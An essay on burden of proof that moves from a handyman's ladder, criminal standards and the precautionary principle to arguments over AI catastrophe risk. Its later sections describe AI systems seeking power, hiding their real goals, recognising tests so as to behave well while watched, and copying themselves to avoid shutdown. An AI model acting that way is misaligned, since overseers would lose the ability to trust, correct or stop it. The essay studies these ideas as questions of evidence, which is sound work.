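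The students chose the second speaker 42% of the time, which is too often to show a firm shared rule that the first speaker should begin the proving. Such a rule might create a duty even if it were arbitrary. Aijaz and colleagues compare rules about who should argue next with the rule of driving on the left, which is useful mainly because other drivers follow it too. If everyone expected the first speaker to begin, people could follow that custom and avoid arguing about who goes first.

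The finding about final challenges is even harder to defend as a custom. Anyone can ask "What's your evidence?" without knowing anything about the subject. If Jim has given no good reason for his own view, asking Pat for evidence doesn't reduce what he has left to prove.

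## How do the stakes of a decision change what must be proved?

The handyman with the short ladder can decline to climb the owner's ladder because he isn't sure it is safe, without having to prove that it is unsafe. If he and the owner were merely curious about the ladder, neither view would win by default, but the handyman would have to stand on it. Dare and Kingsbury say it would be better for a hundred gutters to go uncleaned than for one gutter-cleaner to fall. The handyman can use a comparison like that to work out how sure he needs to be that the ladder is safe.

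### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose the handyman gains 1 if he climbs a safe ladder, loses 99 if he climbs an unsafe one, and neither gains nor loses if he stays on the ground. If he climbs a hundred ladders that are each 99% likely to be safe, he can expect to gain 1 on ninety-nine of them and lose 99 on the other, so on average he breaks even. He should therefore climb only if he is more than 99% sure that a ladder is safe.

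The general rule comes from comparing what he can expect to gain with what he can expect to lose. Climbing is worthwhile if

probability of safety × benefit > probability of danger × loss

Because the two probabilities add up to one, this is the same as

probability of safety > loss ÷ (loss + benefit)

With a loss of 99 and a benefit of 1, the right-hand side is 99 ÷ 100, or 0.99.

How sure someone must be depends only on the ratio of loss to benefit. If both were ten times as large, the handyman would still need to be 99% sure. High stakes therefore raise the standard only when the possible loss is large relative to the benefit. A surgeon deciding whether to remove what looks like a deadly tumour has far more at stake than the handyman, but she may need less certainty because the operation could save the patient's life.

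So far, staying put has cost nothing. Suppose instead that the handyman has climbed out of a window onto the roof, the window has locked behind him, and the owner's ladder is the only way down. A night on the roof would cost him 10. He now has to compare climbing with losing 10, and the rule becomes

probability of safety > (loss − cost of waiting) ÷ (loss + benefit)

This gives a threshold of 0.89. If a thunderstorm is coming and waiting would mean a loss of 50, the threshold drops to 0.49, so he should use the ladder even if it is slightly more likely to be unsafe than safe. If waiting would be as bad as falling, he should use the ladder if there is any chance it is safe.

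Aijaz and colleagues call this sort of difference an expected-utility imbalance. It exists when one option would be more sensible even without evidence either way, because a mistake would have less serious consequences. That option is the default. There is no imbalance at their fork in the road, where a wrong turn makes the traveller late whichever way she goes, so she should probably take the road with more evidence in its favour. Sometimes the default is to do something. An airline passenger who isn't sure whether she wants the in-flight entertainment should take the headphones when they come round.

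Aijaz and colleagues say that nobody who "takes it" that the ladder is unsafe has any burden of proof. This is right if "takes it" means acting as if the ladder were unsafe rather than believing that it is, and they accept that the handyman can decline to climb while remaining undecided. In another version of their case, an insurer forbids anyone to climb a ladder that has not passed a particular test. The handyman could then be right to believe that the ladder is safe and still be right to stay off it.

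### Who has to inspect the ladder?

The formula sets a standard of proof and a default for when nobody meets it, but it doesn't settle who should look for the evidence. The owner could say when he bought the ladder and who last used it. The handyman could check the rungs, and since he uses ladders for a living, he might do it better. As with tax returns and used cars, the answer depends on who has the evidence, who would share it honestly and how hard it would be to find.

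But the default does affect who has a reason to look for evidence. If nobody produces any, the handyman stays on the ground and the gutter stays full of leaves, so the owner needs to persuade him to climb. If the handyman is stuck on the roof in a thunderstorm, he will climb down by default, so anyone who thinks the ladder is rotten needs to say so.

### Ten guilty people and one innocent

Jurors are in a position like the handyman's if convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. William Blackstone, an eighteenth-century English jurist, wrote that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If he meant that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the formula gives a threshold of 10 ÷ 11, or about 0.91. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* uses a ratio of nine to one, which gives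 0.9. If the two mistakes are equally bad, as people often assume in civil cases, the threshold is 0.5, which matches the standard of "more likely than not" used in those cases.

Other people take Blackstone to be describing how many mistakes of each kind courts should make. DeKay (1996) points out in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* that a jury that convicts only when it is 91% sure will not necessarily free ten guilty people for every innocent person it convicts. Suppose a hundred defendants are each 95% likely to be guilty. The jury convicts them all, and we would expect five wrongful convictions and no wrongful acquittals. If each is 80% likely to be guilty, the jury applies the same standard and acquits them all, and we would expect eighty wrongful acquittals and no wrongful convictions. A jury that wanted to make as few mistakes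 as possible would use a threshold of 50%, so a criminal court that uses 91% accepts more mistakes overall to make fewer of the worse kind.

The law professor Louis Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, objects to setting the standard this way. He notes that a more serious criminal charge also makes a wrongful acquittal worse, so seriousness alone does not justify a stricter standard. He mainly objects that a standard chosen by considering only the accused ignores everyone else whose behaviour depends on what courts do. If courts require less evidence, fewer people will commit harmful acts, but more will avoid harmless ones that might get them into trouble. Doctors who fear being sued, for example, may turn away high-risk patients. Kaplow would accept fairly weak evidence against people accused of extremely damaging acts that are easy to deter, as long as this discouraged little worthwhile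 activity. He would require very strong evidence in the opposite case.

Kaplow argues that a stricter standard could even lead to more wrongful convictions. Suppose the police investigate 1,000 crimes a year and 2% of the investigations, or 20, end with the conviction of an innocent person. A stricter standard might reduce this to 1.5%. But if potential criminals became bolder and the number of crimes doubled, there would be 30 wrongful convictions. Kaplow thinks this is plausible in some settings but does not claim it is usual.

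He also shows that judging courts by their mistakes can be misleading. If a town's police give parking tickets at random and a judge upholds half of them by flipping a coin, drivers have no reason to pay the meter, so nobody does. The town therefore convicts only guilty drivers.

Kaplow admits that his approach requires facts that are very hard to get, such as how many people a small change in the standard would deter. Someone who thinks the state wrongs an innocent person by convicting him may also refuse to lower the standard just because doing so would deter other people. But even that person should want to know whether a stricter standard would lead courts to convict more innocent people.

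These effects on past behaviour matter less when an authority is deciding what someone may do next. Kaplow compares granting a licence or approving a drug to choosing a medical treatment. It would be absurd for a doctor to adopt a rule that it is better for ten sick patients to go without surgery than for one healthy patient to have it, without asking what the surgery does. She has to consider how likely the patient is to be ill, how much the treatment would help and how much harm it could do. Similarly, a regulator might approve a drug that helps fewer than half the people who take it, if it helps them greatly and the side effects are mild. This is very close to the ladder rule, and a board deciding whether to allow the release of A's system could reason the same way.

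### Should scientists think about the stakes?

The handyman decides for himself whether to climb, but people often have to rely on what a scientist tells them. Suppose a chemist tests a medicine for a poison. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that we should be very sure before accepting that the medicine doesn't contain a lethal amount. We can accept much weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles is sound, because a faulty buckle does little harm.

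Douglas (2009) emphasises that there is always a gap between the evidence and a scientific theory. A scientist who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide how much evidence is enough. Rudner thought this depends on how bad a mistake would be, so scientists have to make ethical judgments as part of their work. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk. According to Dressel, it is one of the most prominent reasons many specialists now reject the idea that science can or should be free of values.

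Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. The chemist could say that the medicine is 98% likely to be free of the poison, and a hospital could decide that this isn't good enough. A factory using the same liquid to clean its machines might be satisfied with 98%, so no single verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" would suit both.

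But a scientist may have to make risky choices before she can calculate a probability. Douglas's best-known example, from a 2000 article, is a set of studies of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists disagreed about which liver samples showed tumours. If a pathologist counts the doubtful samples as tumours, she is less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to raise a false alarm. She could report every doubtful sample separately, but few people who rely on her would know how to use the list.

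Henschen, in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor the philosopher Isaac Levi, who objected that decisions about how to act depend on value judgments but decisions about what to believe do not. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers.

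Keeping the chemist's estimate of the danger separate from the hospital's decision, where possible, helps avoid counting the same stakes twice. If the chemist exaggerates the danger to be safe and the hospital then applies its own strict standard, the hospital may throw away a medicine its patients need. Even if the chemist can't avoid some cautious choices, she can say which ones she made.

### When caution is also risky

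Dare and Kingsbury connect the ladder to a "precautionary principle", which places the burden of proof on views that would put others at risk if people relied on them. Versions of this principle vary greatly in strength. Governments adopted a weak one in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage. A group of scientists, lawyers and activists proposed a strong one in the Wingspread Statement of 1998. They called for precautions whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even without fully established cause and effect, and placed the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead with the activity.

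The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has little objection to the weak version. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he argues that the strong version is paralysing, because doing nothing also carries risks. Suppose a regulator keeps a heart drug off the market until the manufacturer proves it is safe. This protects some patients from side effects, but others may die without the drug. If the regulator must avoid every option that might cause serious harm, it can neither approve the drug nor refuse it. Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest.

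People who apply the strong version to only one side of a decision in effect treat waiting as harmless. That is nearly true for the gutters, but not for a handyman stuck on the roof in a thunderstorm. Supporters of the principle could reply that someone who waits can usually change their mind later, whereas nobody can bring back an extinct species. This is a good reason to wait when waiting does little harm and we expect to learn more. But a patient's death while waiting for a drug is irreversible too. Sunstein himself favours special precautions against catastrophes whose probability is unknown.

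### "Big bang, low bar"

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the more disastrous a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He thinks people forget this rule because it has no slogan as familiar as "correlation is not causation", and he offers his title as one.

Price supports the rule with a passage by Douglas about how different institutions treat mistakes. An emergency room tries hard not to send home anyone who is having a heart attack, so it examines many people who turn out not to be having one. A criminal court tries harder to avoid the opposite mistake, convicting someone who is innocent. Price adds that when one mistake is much worse than the other, the burden of proof should be heavier on one side. He also mentions ships' captains who do not slow down despite iceberg warnings.

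His most detailed example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The explosion happened because elastic seals called O-rings failed in the booster rockets. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier of "a catastrophe of the highest order". The day before the launch, with freezing weather on the way, he and his colleagues argued for hours that launching was too dangerous. Their managers agreed at first, but gave way after NASA officials objected. One official said he was "appalled" by the advice, and another asked whether the engineers wanted him to wait until April.

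Price therefore advises decision makers facing unfamiliar risks to listen to experts, and to be suspicious of themselves if they start to dislike an expert because of an unwelcome message. They should also expect people whose interests are at stake to attack whoever gives the warning, and should ignore such attacks unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

Price wrote the essay in response to a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. He replied that several leading AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, took the danger seriously, and that *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with enough certainty. He accepted that major figures disagreed about the danger. But since ignoring a real danger would be so harmful, he thought the people who wanted to set it aside needed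 an exceedingly strong case, while the people who raised it needed a much weaker one. He saw no reason to choose between present and future risks, since good regulation would have to deal with both.

Price also suggested how safe AI would have to be. NASA's managers said they were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the physicist Richard Feynman found that its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Price proposed commercial aviation as a better model, where he estimated about one serious accident for every ten million flights. He offered this as a very crude upper limit on the risk we should accept from a technology that could threaten our whole species.

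The *Challenger* case supports Price's rule less than it seems to. A one-in-100 risk is not very small, and the engineers had a specific reason to expect trouble in cold weather. Even if the managers had worried only about fairly probable disasters, they would have been wrong to launch. Waiting for a warmer day would also have done little harm compared with the loss of seven lives. Price acknowledges that the AI case is less clear-cut, because Boisjoly's team had designed the system whose failure they predicted.

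The aviation figure is hard to apply to AI because it is for a single flight, and the equivalent for AI might be one new system or one year of using all of them. The figure is also a limit on how much risk to accept when going ahead with something, whereas Price's slogan is about when to take a risk seriously.

### Looking into a risk, believing in it and acting on it

The handyman's choice shows how much the thresholds for inspecting, refusing to climb and believing can differ. Suppose inspecting the ladder would reveal any danger but lower his payoff by 0.1. If he would otherwise climb, the inspection saves him 99 whenever the ladder is unsafe, so it is worthwhile if the chance of danger is more than 0.1 ÷ 99, or about 0.1%. If he can't inspect the ladder, he should refuse to climb once the chance of danger is more than 1%. But he shouldn't believe that the ladder is unsafe unless this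 is at least more likely than not.

| What the handyman is considering | How likely danger must be |
|---|---|
| Inspecting the ladder before he climbs | More than about 0.1% |
| Refusing to climb if he can't inspect it | More than 1% |
| Believing that the ladder is unsafe | More than 50%, and perhaps much more |

If he thinks there is a 0.5% chance that the ladder is dangerous, he should inspect it if he can and climb it if he can't. Either way, he should believe it is probably safe. He can consistently believe this and still want to look at the rungs, though the owner might find it odd.

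Price's slogan works best as a rule about when to investigate. Investigating is often a small burden compared with the disaster it might prevent, so it takes little evidence to justify. It takes more evidence to justify a precaution with serious drawbacks, because those drawbacks remain even if there was never any danger. The severity of a possible disaster does not make it more likely.

People often confuse the proof needed to justify investigating a danger with the proof needed to show that it is real or to justify a ban. If B asks the licensing board to look into a danger, A may reply that there is no proof the danger is real. This would be a good answer if B had said that the system was dangerous, but it doesn't show that the board shouldn't look. B can make the opposite mistake by showing that a danger deserves investigation and then talking as if the board should already ban the system.

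### Very small chances of enormous harm

The formula seems to go wrong if the possible loss is large enough. Suppose a stranger threatens to use magic to kill a trillion people unless the handyman gives him £5. The handyman thinks there is only a one-in-a-billion chance that the threat is real. But a one-in-a-billion chance of a trillion deaths averages out to a thousand deaths, so it seems he should pay. If he still refuses, the stranger can threaten more people. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God.

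One solution is to ignore any probability below some cutoff. The eighteenth-century naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc, Comte de Buffon, suggested one in 10,000, which was roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. But small risks add up. Someone who ignored 20,000 separate risks of one in 20,000 would have about a 63% chance of disaster. An airline that ignored any risk of less than one in 10,000 per flight would soon lose many of its aircraft.

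A better reply is that the stranger has given the handyman no evidence. For all he knows, the stranger is testing him and will kill a trillion people if he *does* pay. If he has no more reason to believe one story than the other, they cancel out and he can keep his £5. The stranger can also make the threat ten times as large by adding a zero, without offering any more evidence. The handyman can reasonably find the threat less believable as it grows, though it is not obvious that the probability he gives it should always fall fast enough to offset the extra deaths.

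Asteroids are a much better reason for concern. Astronomers know from craters and from counting asteroids that one about ten kilometres across, like the one that wiped out most of the dinosaurs, hits the Earth roughly once in 100 million years. The chance of such an impact in the next century is therefore about one in a million. If it would kill all eight billion of us, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths. That easily justifies paying for telescopes to look for dangerous asteroids, but it would not justify moving everyone underground.

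People can also be wrong about how small a risk is. Price asks whether experts who dismiss a danger have allowed for the possibility that they are mistaken. Suppose an engineer calculates that a new reactor has a one-in-a-billion chance of exploding, but one in a thousand calculations of this kind contains a serious error. If the chance of an explosion is one in 100 when the calculation is wrong, the overall chance is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the engineer's figure.

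This argument doesn't help the stranger, even though the handyman could also be wrong about magic. If the engineer's calculation is wrong, we lose our main reason for thinking that the reactor is safe, and we know that reactors can explode. But the handyman has no reason to think that paying would help, even if he is wrong about magic. Someone who warns of a catastrophe needs some evidence that sets it apart from the disasters anyone could make up, but they don't have to show that it is likely.

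## Do predictions of AI catastrophe need more proof than denials of them?

Price's rule covers when people should look into a possible disaster, but not how likely they should think it is. Someone who says that AI will destroy humanity is making a prediction, and so is someone who says it won't. If both care only about the truth, they must meet the same standard of proof. Many people still feel that the sceptic has less to explain, because such a catastrophe would be unlike anything that has happened before.

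### How unusual is this century?

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to quantify the feeling that a forecast is too wild to believe. He thinks people who feel this way usually have in mind a simple way of looking at the world that makes the forecast improbable. If a founder says that her startup will be the next Google, most of us think of how few startups have grown that large. Karnofsky treats this initial estimate as a prior and the "burden of proof" as the further evidence needed to overcome it, just as a doctor testing for a rare disease needs enough evidence to overcome the low odds that a patient has it.

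Karnofsky gave this century a 15–30% chance of being the most important in history, because AI might shape everything that came afterwards. People have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If our future is about as long as our past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries in total, and only one can be the most important. That gives a prior probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as he thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

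He then picks a different reference class, the group of cases used to set a starting probability. He asks when humanity might launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy, instead of treating this century as a random draw from all centuries. He thinks it reasonable to expect this within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give it a 10% chance within the next 100 centuries. Either way, each century has about a 1 in 1,000 chance. Bayes' rule shows how much easier this starting probability makes it to reach the bottom of his range.

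| Prior for "the most important century" | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 15% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | About 1.8 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 18,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 180 |

Karnofsky moved from the first row to the last before considering any evidence specifically about AI. The last row also depends on the assumption that humanity will probably spread through the galaxy, which many people doubt. So a sceptic and a believer can each choose a reasonable-sounding reference class and demand that the other provide enough evidence to overcome it.

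Karnofsky distrusts any reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to conclude that they weren't in it. But the same reasoning would give the right answer in every other century. Whether a low prior is reasonable depends on whether good evidence could overcome it, and no evidence can if someone refuses to look at it because the claim sounds wild.

Another argument for a low prior is that the world economy has grown by only a few per cent a year for two centuries, whereas AI that automated scientific research might double it every year. Karnofsky replies that growth sped up over the longer run of history. One projection of that trend has growth exploding between 2043 and 2065, though its author warned against taking the dates literally, partly because the model fits the Industrial Revolution badly.

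Karnofsky also drew on a report that ignores nearly everything about AI except how long and how hard people have tried to build it. The simplest rule of this kind comes from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. After n failures in a row, the chance of at least one success in the next m attempts is

m ÷ (n + m + 1)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of what people do with their minds. If every year from 1956 to 2021 counts as a failed attempt to build it, the chance of success by 2036 is 15 ÷ 81, or about 19%. If people had been failing for 10,000 years, the chance would be about 0.15%. The report used more elaborate versions of this method and gave best guesses of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

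Those figures are now out of date. They describe what someone should have thought in 2021 knowing only how much effort had gone into AI. In July 2026 the forecasting website Metaculus showed October 2032 as the date for the first general AI system. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported in June 2026 that its median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrived by then, expected it in 2050. The two used different definitions, which may explain some of the gap.

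However, predicting when AGI will arrive is different from predicting that it will cause a catastrophe. Someone could expect AGI in 2032 and expect it to be harmless. Predicting disaster requires a further argument for why powerful AI would lead to it.

### A chain of premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2022) sets out one of the most careful versions of the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. He breaks it into six premises about what will happen by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

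| Premise | Probability, given the ones above it |
|---|---|
| People can afford to build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power against people's wishes than ones that will but look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power after release and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
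| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that ruins humanity's long-term prospects | 95% |
| **All six** | **About 5%** |

The argument looks weak when laid out as a series of steps, because a sceptic needs only one of them to fail. Even someone who finds every step fairly convincing can end up giving the conclusion a low probability. If she gives each step 80%, the conclusion gets 51% after three steps, 26% after six and 11% after ten. People dislike giving very high probabilities to anything, so an author can make almost any conclusion look improbable by dividing the argument for it into enough steps.

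Carlsmith knew about this problem, so he tried the argument with only three premises and also restated it as a case for thinking we will be fine. He got about 5% for catastrophe each time, but he had adjusted his numbers to agree, so these were not independent checks. With his lowest and highest plausible figures, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. He also called the total a lower bound, since AI systems could take power in some way that doesn't fit all six premises. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

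Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, argues that such totals mislead for another reason. People are so unsure about each step that an average hides the most likely situation. He estimates the risk at about 1.6% and thinks we probably live in a world where it is below 3%. But that second claim is compatible with a much higher overall probability. If there is a 60% chance that the risk is 1% and a 40% chance that it is 20%, the risk is probably below 3%, yet the overall probability is 8.6%.

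A sceptic can also dispute a single step in the argument for catastrophe. Several mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to prove that agents with a wide variety of goals would find it useful to gain power. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad sets out five challenges for these proofs and argues that they apply to two of the best-known proofs. Even a sound proof about most *possible* goals would not show which goals training produces. Almost every possible book-length sequence of letters is gibberish, but this tells you little about the books in a shop.

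### Routes to survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the question round and ask how humanity would survive. They describe four ways:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- People can reliably detect and disable any system that would.

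They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. Humanity dies only if the danger gets through all four. If each has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%.

Cappelen and colleagues say that this framing puts the burden of proof on sceptics, who can no longer just call the catastrophe story speculative. Sceptics must say which survival story they believe, and each has problems. For example, a ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every country would have a reason to break it. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the first two stories comes true. To keep the risk of destruction below 5%, she must also think that, if both fail, there is a more than 75% chance that one of the other two would save us.

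This is a good question to ask a sceptic, but the arithmetic is the same as Carlsmith's. Each survival story is a way for one of the premises of a catastrophe argument to fail. Both methods multiply the chances of several things going wrong, so the estimated risk falls as an author lists more of them. A sceptic who accepts the new framing can lower the estimate by adding survival stories. The blogger Matthew Adelstein did something like this in 2025 when he reviewed a book predicting that AI would kill everyone. He listed five ways for humanity to avoid disaster and gave them chances of 10%, 70%, 70%, 60% and 20%, each assuming that the earlier ones had failed, which left a risk of about 2.6%.

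Cappelen and colleagues also compare a pessimist, who gives each story a 10% chance, with a strong optimist, who gives each 90%. The pessimist puts the chance of destruction at 65.61% and the optimist puts it at 0.01%, so the pessimist thinks destruction 6,561 times likelier. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply this ratio to survival, which the optimist thinks only about three times likelier than the pessimist does. As with "safe" and "dangerous", the same disagreement can look enormous or modest depending on whether someone compares the chances of destruction or of survival.

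The 6.25% is not directly comparable to Carlsmith's 5%. Carlsmith estimated the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider a few thousand years and include disasters in which terrorists misuse AI. They also made up the 50% figures to illustrate the method, whereas Carlsmith reported what he believed.

### When the steps depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one is estimated as if the earlier steps had already happened. People find this hard because they have to imagine having already been wrong several times.

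Suppose you think AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, each of four safeguards has a 10% chance of working, and if it is easy, each has a 90% chance. The chance that all four fail is about 33%, halfway between 65.61% if control is hard and 0.01% if it is easy. You would give any one safeguard a 50% chance of working, but multiplying four 50% chances of failure would wrongly give 6.25%.

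Simple multiplication gives the wrong answer because the first failure is evidence that you are in the hard case. Once one safeguard has failed, you should be 90% sure of that, so the second is 82% likely to fail as well. The same applies to a chain of premises. If Carlsmith's first three premises came true, he might decide that the world was worse at handling AI than he had thought. Raising his probability for the fourth premise from 65% to 85% and for the fifth from 40% to 60% would double his total to about 10%.

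This kind of dependence therefore raises the risk in both framings, but it doesn't follow that every estimate from a chain is too low. Carlsmith asked for conditional probabilities and may have accounted for the dependence correctly. Dependence could also lower the risk, since a frightening accident at one step might make people more careful at the next. A critic who objects that someone has multiplied too many numbers should be able to say which number is wrong.

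### Probabilities without a method

Some sceptics think we should not trust any of these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) compare such estimates to a claim that aliens have an 80% chance of landing within ten years, which nobody would accept without asking where the figure came from.

A forecaster could estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in three ways. The first is to count past cases, as car insurers do, but there are no past cases of AI destroying a species. The second is to use a well-tested theory. Asteroid researchers can do both, because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand the physics of large ones. The risk from AI depends on how technology and governments will develop, and nobody has a reliable model of either. That leaves the forecaster's own judgment,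 and judgments vary widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record isn't enough to show whom to trust. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, showing that the first forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring rule and about a trillion with another. A forecaster could therefore greatly exaggerate every remote danger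 and still have an excellent score.

This result depends on the mix of questions. If the second forecaster gave a 1% chance to each of a thousand independent one-in-a-million events, about ten of them should happen by her figures. When none did, it would be clear that she had exaggerated. Such errors are therefore detectable in principle, but the test would have to use other rare events, and a forecaster who judges the risk of dam failures well might still judge the risk from AI badly.

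Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to study it and then spend their time with others who worry. Carlsmith says much the same about himself and his friends. AI developers, however, have a reason to underestimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor give less attention to reasons forecasters might underestimate it. They justify this by saying that the burden of evidence is asymmetric, because people use high estimates to argue for restricting others' freedom. That may be a fair point about what governments owe the public, but it gives someone who only wants to know the truth no reason to check for one bias and ignore the other.

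In a comment on AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, Aryeh Englander asks whether uncertainty also weakens their claim that restricting AI would increase the risk. If nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. The same reasoning applies to beliefs about how large the risk is. Showing that an estimate of 10% has no sound basis is a reason to stop relying on it, but, as with Shah's advice, not having seen a prediction justified is different from believing it won't come true. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% instead still has to say why, perhaps by arguing that most predictions of doom have been wrong.

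### Cautious about what?

People who expect AI to have modest effects often call their view conservative. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned about advanced AI, thinks this use of the word confuses conservative predictions, which sound normal, with conservative decisions, which will turn out all right even if the prediction is wrong.

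He borrows an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky about a company building a toll bridge. To be cautious about revenue, the company should assume that half as many drivers will come as it expects, but to be cautious about engineering, it should assume ten times as many as it expects, most of them driving heavy trucks. Using the revenue forecast to choose the steel would risk other people's lives.

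Like Price's rule, this is a reason to plan for dangerous AI rather than evidence that it is likely. Bensinger thinks disaster is very probable, but on other grounds. His point also counts against sceptics who assume that a normal-sounding prediction needs no defence. In his view, every consistent account of the future of AI has at least one strange consequence, so nobody can win the argument just by pointing out that someone else's account is strange.

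### Could anything count against the prediction?

The book Adelstein reviewed was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They make a much stronger claim than Carlsmith. They argue that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task, will kill everyone if anyone builds it with anything like current methods.

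Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish hard predictions from easy ones. We can predict that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though we can't predict where each molecule will go. They think the same is true of superintelligence. Developers train an AI system and see what goals result, rather than writing the goals themselves. Humans evolved a taste for energy-rich food, then invented sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to go wrong in a similar way and produce goals that nobody chose. They argue that although we can't tell what those goals would be, very few possible goals would be best served by keeping us alive, and that we would get no second attempt if the first superintelligence turned out badly.

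Reviewers objected to several of these steps. Clara Collier, an editor of the magazine *Asterisk*, thought the argument relied on AI improving very suddenly without properly showing that it would. If it improved gradually, people could learn from the failures of weaker systems. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. The philosopher William MacAskill, who takes the danger seriously, thought the argument moved too quickly from imperfect goals to catastrophic ones. He also thought evolution was a poor comparison, because developers can examine a system's behaviour during training and correct it.

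These objections are more damaging to Yudkowsky and Soares than they would be to Carlsmith. Someone who claims a 5% risk can admit that AI may well improve gradually, but someone nearly certain of disaster needs to rule that out or show that it would make no difference. A sceptic who puts the risk at one in a thousand likewise can't be unsure about many steps.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), the founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, complained more generally that predictions of AI catastrophe are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. People who expect disaster say they warned us if an AI system lies or breaks rules, and can say it is hiding its real goals if it behaves well. The charge would be fair against anyone who treated both results as support for their prediction.

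Under Bayes' rule, if bad behaviour would make the theory more probable, good behaviour must make it less probable. Suppose B gives the theory a 20% chance of being right, and expects a system to misbehave in tests with a probability of 80% if the theory is right and 40% if it is wrong. B should raise the 20% estimate to 33% if the system misbehaves and lower it to 8% if the system behaves well.

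Systems that can recognise a test are a harder case. Carlsmith expects more capable systems to be better at predicting which misbehaviour people would catch, so we might see fewer warning signs even if nobody had solved the problem. B might then expect misbehaviour with probability 0.5 if the theory is right, instead of 0.8. Bad behaviour would raise B's confidence in the theory from 20% to only 24%, and good behaviour would lower it to only 17%. The theory is still testable, but testing it gets harder as the systems become more dangerous.

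Sceptics can't fairly demand to see an AI catastrophe before they believe predictions of one, just as nobody can fairly demand a video of apes evolving into humans. But people who expect disaster should say in advance which results would make them less worried, such as researchers learning to read a system's goals directly and finding them harmless.

### Twenty-two people who couldn't agree

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, to find out what would change their minds. The worried group were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. The two groups spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for questions on which they could make progress.

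The institute reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). By the end, the median worried participant put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12%. Neither group had moved much towards the other.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. Even so, they expected the answer to narrow the gap of roughly 20 percentage points by only about one point.

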